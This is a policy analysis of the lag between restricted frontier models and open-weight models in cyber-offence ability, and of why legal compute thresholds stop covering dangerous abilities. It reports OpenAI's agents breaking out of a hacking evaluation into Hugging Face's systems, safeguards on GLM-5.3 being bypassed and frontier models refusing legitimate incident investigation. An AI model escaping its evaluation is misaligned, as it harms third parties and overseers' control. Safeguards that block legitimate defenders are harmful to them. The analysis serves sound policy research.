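A lag of 4, 7 or 10 months from 7 April would put an open-weight match in August 2026, November 2026 or February 2027. Anthropic expected many other companies to build models of this class within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, which means between October 2026 and April 2027. Results so far differ by ability.

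| Ability | Mythos Preview | Open-weight result | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a showcased flaw in a given piece of code | found it unaided | all eight smaller models tested, April | yes, at once |
| Building complete exploits (ExploitBench) | 14% of attempts | GLM-5.3: 12%, August | yes, after about 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 165 | GLM-5.3: 160, October | no |
| 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 6 of 10 runs | Kimi K3: 1 of 10, July | no |

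The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that AISLE, a company that hunts for bugs with AI, gave eight smaller models pieces of code from Anthropic's published examples. All eight found a serious memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. But AISLE had already picked out the right function, and locating that function in a whole operating system is much of the work of finding the flaw. The models were also inconsistent. On a flaw in OpenBSD, gpt-oss-120b worked out the full published exploit, while Qwen3 32B judged the code safe.

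Open-weight models took longer to catch up at writing exploits than at finding flaws. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits, even though he had just seen GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Code at finding one common type of access-control flaw. GLM-5.3 then matched Mythos Preview's rate of complete exploits in Anthropic's test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) says Z.ai reported an overall ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3. That is consistent with Anthropic's result, since CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, although the two testers may have used different set-ups.

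GLM-5.3 does less well on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That is five points below Mythos Preview. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. They also note that the index's lag of six to seven months runs to October, so the lag was about two months shorter when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

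The evidence on network attacks is older and more limited. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the version of Mythos Preview given to Anthropic's partners completed AISI's simulated company attack in six of ten runs, and an earlier version in three. The partners' version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten runs, which no model had done before. Kimi K3 completed the company attack once, which is clearly worse than six, but its difference from three could be due to chance. GLM-5.3's results on Irregular's simulated attacks aren't comparable because those attacks use different networks.

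Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes his earlier claim that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". That claim is too strong, because the four-month prediction was right for one important ability but the broader match had not happened by late October. A later model may have closed the gap. Raschka's measure of general ability put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed frontier in early December, but Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested.

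The match on the index is slower partly because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend. After such a large advance, a lag measured on ordinary ones tends to underestimate how long followers will take to catch up. It can still be accurate for a single skill if a follower trains hard for that skill, as Z.ai did.

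### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It announced the model on 14 August, held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, and first let selected security partners use it in controlled environments. eWeek quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety in China, as saying he believed no Chinese developer had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted partners took part in the safety evaluation.

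Z.ai's schedule put the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert wrote that the weights had come out more than a month earlier, which fits that date. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights came out 143 days after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview, and Z.ai's delay accounted for 14 of those days.

Two weeks is enough to test a model and warn a few software makers, but not enough for most users to install fixes. Z.ai says its GLM models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Axios reports that the company rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high. Volunteers maintain many such projects and could hardly have fixed that many flaws in 14 days. Z.ai added safeguards during the two weeks, but Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques. Z.ai acknowledged that it could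 not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. It began releasing the model on 3 September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, only to selected customers.

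This kind of restriction lets far more people use the model for other work, but it can fail sooner. Anyone can send requests to the public version, so a trick that defeats the safeguards would give users the restricted ability before any open-weight model has it. The testing group Far.ai found hundreds of such tricks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The developer of a closed model can block a trick once it learns of it, though.

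The same lags of 4, 7 and 10 months would put an open-weight match for Astra in January, April or July 2027. On the cyber index, Astra scored 171 in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. A test by the evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference between restricted and open models. Models tried to break into two simulated companies, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, Daybreak scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. Two scenarios are too few to outweigh the index, but the results suggest that the restricted model's advantage is mainly on harder attacks.

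The restriction on Astra is meant to delay the spread of hacking abilities like those seen in AISI's latest test. AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra took control of it in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so for $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

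Defenders therefore have to prepare for several overlapping delays. Attackers could download GLM-5.3 before Astra was on sale, and Astra's delay started while companies were still fixing flaws that Mythos-class models had found. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Pilz and colleagues use "critical period" for much the same idea. Toner argues that governments should use this time to build defences, because they cannot keep the ability scarce indefinitely.

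Toner argues that a policy aimed at the frontier has to cover only the largest training runs, which stay expensive and few, while a policy aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover everyone who can reach that ability, a group that grows as the cost falls. She compares the second kind of policy to controlling uranium in a world where a bomb needs less of it every year. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent nonproliferation would become more intrusive and less effective over time.

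In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argued that controls on how AI spreads become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with harmful ones.

Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a time because that lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders who know an ability is coming can start preparing before any model has it. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If she was right, at least a year of it had passed for governments by the end of 2026, however long the lag in biology turns out to be.

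She cautions that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Her argument covers misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control. She adds that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, so they disagree with her less than their language suggests.

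### How the lag compares with the time defences take

Suppose a defence takes *D* months to put in place and the restriction lasts *L* months. If defenders start work on the first day of the restriction, the public is exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *L* is longer. The values of *D* below are invented.

| Time the defence takes | Exposure with no restriction | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag | With a 10-month lag |
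|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | none | none | none |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 32 months | 29 months | 26 months |

If attacks come at a steady rate, a seven-month delay prevents all the harm in the first row, 58% in the second and 19% in the third. A short delay is worth having even when the defence takes years, though it helps most when the delay is about as long as the defence takes. This assumes that defenders use the delay to prepare. If they wait until the open-weight model appears, the same harm comes seven months later.

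Software defences fall mostly in the first two rows. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which fits within the 143 days that Anthropic's partners had. Installing the fix is often slower. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, and 59 days later the attack disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the update. Releasing a fix can also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that an open-weight model can turn a fix into a working exploit before users receive the update.

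A lag of four to seven months is thus long enough to repair the most important software if its makers have access from the beginning. It is too short for organisations that update slowly or run equipment nobody maintains. The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Biological defences can take much longer. The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but regulators authorised the first fully tested ones about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. Vaccinating most people took many more months. Even a ten-month lag is shorter than that, and the lag in biology may be shorter still. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web.

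These numbers make the comparison look more favourable than it is, because work on a specific vaccine can begin only after someone has identified the pathogen, so a buffer before an attack doesn't help with it. Governments can use the buffer for defences that work against many pathogens, which include most of Toner's examples: screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks, monitoring for outbreaks, and building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Screening rules and stockpiles could be ready within a year or so if governments treated them as urgent, but researchers have spent far longer than any plausible lag on broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine.

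### Open models in the hands of defenders

Restrictions can also slow down the people they are meant to help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, so safeguards that don't distinguish between the two block both.

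Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Both can be right about different defenders. Hugging Face had skilled staff who could use an open model within days, while a hospital has to wait for a supplier to build the same ability into a product. Cost also favours wider use. In the Vals test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, and a small company could afford to test its own network with DeepSeek.

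The incident supports approving defenders faster more than it supports publishing weights early. If Hugging Face had already been approved to use a strong closed model without those refusals, it wouldn't have needed GLM-5.2. But no company can approve every legitimate defender in advance, least of all those in countries it excludes, and an open-weight model may be the only strong one available to defenders without approval.

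A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm. Disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then surged, and reported hacks increased, in what security workers called "Black October". Lambert still holds most of his view but is less comfortable with the word "fine". The disclosures can't settle the dispute, because defenders with closed models may have found many of the flaws, and disclosure is the first step towards a fix.

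Limited harm in September would not have proved Lambert's point either, because we would expect it whether the delay had worked or the danger had been small from the start. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, the Glasswing companies had been finding flaws for almost five months. If Mythos had been open-weight in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had yet repaired.

### Why the first release ends the restriction

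Suppose several developers can eventually match a restricted model, and developer *i* would publish the weights of its version *L*ᵢ months after the restriction began. The restriction lasts until the first of them publishes, so its length in months is the smallest *L*ᵢ. Even if four out of five developers agree never to publish, it lasts only until the fifth does.

A restriction therefore becomes more fragile as the number of capable developers grows. If each has an 80% chance of holding back a dangerous model, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 33% with five developers and 11% with ten. In reality, their decisions are not independent. A single order from the Chinese government could hold back most of the leading open-weight models, which would lengthen the delay more than several separate promises from American companies.

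A developer can end a restriction's effect without being the strongest overall. Moonshot's Kimi K3 set the open-weight record for general ability, but it was Z.ai that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits a month later.

American rules do not apply to the developers who matter most here. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but has not covered open-weight ones. Reviewing closed models can give defenders more time before a capability becomes public, but it can't delay Z.ai's releases. If the review also delays defenders' access, they lose part of that extra time.

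A developer also cannot take a release back. Coder40-95's *GLM 5.3 GGUF* offers a compressed version of GLM-5.3 with instructions for running it on a private machine, and Z.ai could not recall that version by deleting its own. Restrictions on stronger models still limit access to capabilities the open model lacks. People who download GLM-5.3 get an exploit builder about as good as Mythos Preview, but nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 can take over a hardened network as Astra did.

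## How fast compute thresholds lose their reach

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model. If training the first model with some ability took ten times the threshold, published rates of catch-up progress imply that developers can match that ability with less compute than the threshold 7 to 25 months later, with about a year as the best guess. A fixed threshold therefore cannot keep models with a dangerous ability under the law for long, though regulators can still use thresholds to pick out the newest and largest models for scrutiny if they keep revising them.

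### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | in force | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
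| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | in force since January 2026 | A public report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days, plus a published safety framework from large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with the state |

None of these rules bans training a model above its compute threshold. The American order set the first working threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general one, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a small scale.

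The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer can contest this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still uses the original figure of 10²⁵.

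California's legislature explains the purpose of its threshold in the findings of SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law is meant to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature adds that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

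On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that bring the RAISE Act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Both state laws face some political risk. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

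### How long an ability stays above the line

Suppose a developer first reaches an ability with training compute *C*, and the law applies above a threshold *T*. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *f* each year, then after *t* years it is *C*/*f*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *T* and solving for *t* gives the time until the ability is within reach below the threshold:

*t* = log(*C*/*T*) / log *f*

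| Compute of the first model | *f* = 3 | *f* = 10 | *f* = 16 | *f* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 50 times | 43 months | 20 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 24 months | 20 months | 13 months |

If the first model with a given ability only just exceeds the threshold, the law will cover that ability for very little time. To cover it for a year at *f* = 10, regulators would have to set the threshold at a tenth of the compute the ability first requires, so they would need to know that amount in advance.

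OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, the model that took over AISI's hardened network. If training took 10²⁷ FLOP (an invented figure), then at *f* = 10 a developer could reach the same ability below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after about one year, and below the European threshold after about two. At *f* = 3, it would take about two years and four years, respectively.

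The formula can give a date that is too early or too late. It estimates when a model below the line becomes possible, but someone still has to train that model. The date will be too late if the first model was inefficient, because *C* should be the least compute that would have been enough at the start.

### Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5

According to the table of models that Epoch AI published in May 2026, xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, took an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 147.4 on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 86 times less. In under seven months, an ability that had first appeared at 50 times the European threshold was available in an open-weight model below it.

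The 86-fold fall in 202 days is a poor measure of progress. It equates to a factor of about 3,200 a year, whereas even at *f* = 60 the formula predicts that a fall of that size would take 13 months. The main problem is that Grok 4 was not the first model at that level. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 with a score of 147.3, and its compute is unknown. If o3 took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's figure, the fall to Kimi K2.5 would be ninefold over 9.4 months, or about 16× a year.

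Another row in the table supports the same point without relying on a guess about o3. Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 16 days after Grok 4. The Qwen model scored 145.8, less than two points below Grok 4, with about a hundredth of the compute, so Grok 4 used far more compute than its score required.

The numbers are also rough. Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for Grok 4 as speculative, and the uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap almost entirely (144.4 to 154.3 for Grok 4 and 145.1 to 154.6 for Kimi K2.5). Better compute estimates would not remove the problem, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek's revised R1 scored 142.2 three months later with 4.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI is more confident in both of these compute figures, yet they imply that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor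 of about 4,000 a year.

However, the reason the later model needed less compute does not matter for the threshold. A regulator who relied on the 10²⁵ FLOP line to keep abilities like Grok 4's under supervision would have failed by January 2026, and arguably within 16 days. On the May 2026 scores, every model that set the open-weight record between May 2025 and January 2026 was below the line. Epoch AI puts all four (the revised R1, Qwen3-235B Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around half the European threshold.

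### Two opposite failures

As training gets more efficient, models with a given dangerous ability can eventually be trained with less compute than a fixed threshold. Growing budgets and cheaper chips also push more models over the threshold, including many far from the frontier. These are the access and performance effects from the first section, from a regulator's perspective.

The second failure is already visible in Europe. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million. At the same price per operation, a model at the European threshold costs about $10 million, and one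 at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million. If the number of chip operations a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, those costs will fall to a quarter of their current level in four years.

The two failures need opposite fixes. Regulators have to lower the compute threshold each year to keep covering a given ability, but raise it to cover only the frontier.

How much each failure matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to contain an ability has to cover every model that has it, because a single open-weight model below the threshold makes the ability available to anyone. If regulators only want to identify new frontier models, the threshold just has to cover the first model to show each new ability. Developers usually reach new abilities with their largest training runs, so the threshold can still cover those models even as smaller models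 below it gain older abilities. By then, regulators and defenders should have had time to study the older abilities in models above the threshold. A threshold used this way may also cover too many models, which spreads a regulator's staff thinly and burdens companies whose models pose no new danger, but regulators can fix that by raising the threshold.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that training compute is the best available first filter because it roughly tracks ability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They thought tests of the model itself, rather than its training compute, should decide which safety measures it needs.

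Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued the opposite the same year in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She considered the existing thresholds short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policymaker briefing that draws on her paper, makes two separate objections, that compute is a poor measure of ability and that ability is a poor measure of risk. Cohere sells models and has an interest in lighter regulation, but the objections don't depend on that interest.

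Heim and Koessler's defence works only if the most capable models are also the ones that use the most compute. GPT-5 may be an exception. In Epoch AI's table, it set the ECI record in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold but below the 10²⁶ that California and New York chose. Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower with five times the compute of the state threshold. Neither state law was in force then, and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. If it is right, a threshold meant to identify frontier models would have missed the highest-scoring model while covering a weaker one.

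This is a stronger objection than the fact that old abilities come to need less compute than the threshold, because it affects the purpose thresholds suit best. It suggests that 10²⁶ was too high for a filter in 2025, even though 10²⁵ was starting to cover too many models. Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter because developers can rebut them, as the EU allows, but a dangerous model that never triggered a review is much harder to notice.

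### Lowering or indexing the number

The simplest remedy for the first failure is to divide the threshold by *f* each year. The European threshold would then fall from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP in three years at *f* = 10, or a little over six at *f* = 3. MIRI's own proposal would require approval for training above 10²² FLOP, a level MIRI chose because it thought hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. An indexed threshold would therefore reach people at home within about that time. Toner's comparison with uranium describes the same outcome.

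Indexing also requires a value for *f*, and plausible values range from 2 to 50. If a law lowers its threshold threefold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold, then after two years the threshold has fallen by a factor of 9 and the compute needed by a factor of 100. Developers can then reach that ability with about an eleventh of the threshold compute. If the two rates are reversed, the threshold ends up about eleven times lower than necessary, and the law covers models it doesn't need to.

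Existing laws mostly provide for changes in the other direction. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that the definition of a frontier model applies to models at the frontier. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. This is a sensible way to keep the definition current, but it will exclude models that match only the abilities of older frontier models. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. New York's office only has to include any recommended updates in an annual report, starting in 2028.

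The EU has the most flexible procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. If the threshold is meant to cover a fixed level of ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models can reach that level with less compute. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as many ordinary models pass it.

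### Counting post-training and inference

California and New York both count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications towards the 10²⁶ total. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also include the generation of synthetic training data. These rules matter for models near a threshold, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The European threshold is 1.7 times the published estimate of Kimi K2.5's training compute, which leaves out post-training and data generation. The model would cross the threshold if those came to about 70% of the estimate, but nobody outside Moonshot knows whether they did.

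Full counting is worth doing, but it delays the problem only once, because the compute needed for a given ability would keep falling at the same rate. If full counting doubled every model's measured compute, the ability would drop below the threshold 3.6 months later at *f* = 10, or 7.6 months later at *f* = 3.

Compute thresholds can also miss people who start from someone else's model. California's law applies to a developer who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on hacking would fall far short, however much compute the original developer used. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended text does not.

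Inference compute, which is used to run a finished model, is harder to include in a threshold than training compute because it depends on the user. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warned that a rapid shift from training to inference compute could "derail" governance by training thresholds. A second version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says only that the shift could undermine such measures. The worry is that a developer could train a model below the threshold, then let it reason long enough to perform like one trained far above it.

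*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written as part of a fellowship at MIRI, uses published benchmark results to compare how many tokens models trained with different amounts of compute need to reach the same score. The best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while the best trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper estimates that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Token counts also overstate the difference in inference compute, because each token usually takes less computation in a smaller model.

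So a model trained just below a threshold can sometimes match one trained with ten times more compute by using perhaps 14 to 25 times as many tokens. But on every benchmark, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given token budget. Matching a model trained with a thousand times more compute would take about 16,000 times the inference at his exchange rate, and scores would level off long before that. On a hard scientific programming test, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models gained five times as much per extra token as the smaller one.

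The extra inference is a barrier only while running models is expensive. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 13-fold a year, one to two years of falling prices would offset a 14- to 25-fold increase in inference. Ruiloba Portilla also did not study repeated sampling, in which a user runs many attempts and keeps the one that works. Repeated sampling matters for hacking because success is easy to check.

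Ord's second concern is that developers could use long reasoning to produce better training data, train a new model of similar size on it, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla found signs that the conditions for this exist. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, which makes it cheap to run them and generate data with them. But public data cannot show whether any developer is running such a loop. If one is, a law that counts only training will miss the compute used to generate data, while a law that counts data generation will cover at least some of it.

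### Testing abilities directly

A legal test of capability would avoid most of these problems, because a model that can build exploits would qualify whether its training took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The European Commission can already designate models by their capabilities, so in principle it could apply the Act's duties to Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5.3 without changing the compute threshold.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that nobody can measure a model's abilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late to contain. Developers can, however, estimate compute before training begins. For an open-weight model, the last useful time to test is before the weights are released. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its release, but they had no power to stop publication.

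The two approaches work better together, because regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine before release and tests to decide what happens next. Most specialists seem to favour a combination like this. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements in late 2024. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

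A combination still needs some way to find dangerous models below the compute line. Performance is the most practical signal, so regulators could test any model that comes close to the best open-weight score on a few private benchmarks, whatever its training compute. AISI and CAISI already choose models to test without waiting for a legal threshold, as they did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But they lack the authority to act on the results, especially when the developer is in another country.

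### Regulating companies by size

California and New York use company size as a second test. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined a large developer by its compute but switched to revenue when it amended its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

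This helps with the second failure, because a small company whose model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP avoids the most expensive duties. It doesn't help with the first, because revenue matters only once a model exceeds the compute threshold. A rich developer whose efficient model stays below the threshold has no duties under either law. Z.ai reportedly earns about $1 billion a year, twice the revenue limit, but SB 53 would apply to GLM-5.3 only if training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Z.ai has not published how much compute it used.

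Revenue is also a weak sign of what a company can build. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has many customers. During the start-up's first year, California would require a basic report on the model and notice of any serious incident, but not a published assessment of catastrophic risk.

A test based on company size instead of training compute would cover rich companies however efficiently they trained their models. Regulators could measure size by total spending on AI research, which includes experiments, data and failed runs as well as the final training run. This test would cover the leading developers more reliably as algorithms improve, because they will go on spending heavily. It would still not confine any given ability to the companies it covers, because the access effect eventually brings that ability within the budget of companies too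 small to be covered.

### Following the best open-weight model

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, along with closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

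The exemption was based on the fact that guarding a closed model's weights achieves little once anyone can download a better model. A control with this exemption automatically stops covering closed models once open-weight models surpass them. It therefore needs no estimate of *f* and doesn't require companies to protect an ability that has already spread. For the same reason, it cannot stop abilities from spreading through open-weight models. It protects only the closed frontier's lead over the best open-weight model, which on recent evidence is several months of progress.

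When a restriction ends depends heavily on how officials measure a model's power. Grok 4 used 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, so Kimi K2.5's release would not have lifted any compute-based restriction on Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 had a slightly higher ECI score, so a restriction based on ECI would have ended in January 2026. Measuring power by compute would keep many pointless controls in place, because open-weight developers tend to match closed models with much less compute.

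A clause based on a general score would have the opposite problem of lifting controls too early. Kimi K3 beat every earlier open-weight model on the ECI but was far behind the American models at hacking. If the clause had lifted controls on closed models that ranked level with it on the ECI, some of them would have been much better at building exploits than any model the public could download. A sound clause would compare models separately on each dangerous ability and lift a control only when an open-weight model had matched the ability that justified it.

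California's law has no such exemption. It excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A closed developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk by pointing out that an open-weight model gives the same information. That makes sense for a transparency law, because knowing what closed models can do remains useful after other models can do the same.

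### Much lower limits, with limits on research

All of these remedies take *f* as given, but MIRI proposes to reduce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit the scale of training and restrict some AI research, to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until they can do so safely.

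| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | allowed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | needs a declaration and advance approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Using models that existed before the agreement | allowed |

The upper limit is a quarter of the compute R1 took and a tenth of the European threshold. MIRI defends such low numbers as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require. It did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, and it accepts that limits this low would rule out useful systems. Negotiators could change the numbers and exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

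The research limits would keep the compute thresholds effective for longer. At *f* = 10, the compute needed for an ability falls from 10²⁵ FLOP to the 10²⁴ limit in a year. If restrictions on research cut *f* to 1.5, the same fall takes 5.7 years. As *f* approaches 1, the time grows without bound. Inspectors would enforce the research limits partly through a list of permitted methods, which would let approved training runs use algorithms from before the agreement but not newer ones.

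Progress made before the agreement takes effect would still weaken its compute limit. MIRI imagined a delay of one to two years. At *f* = 10, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what took 10²⁶ FLOP when MIRI chose the limit. Because 10²⁶ FLOP is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a limit that looked far below the frontier would by then permit a model at least as good as the best of August 2025. At *f* = 3, the limit would permit only what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

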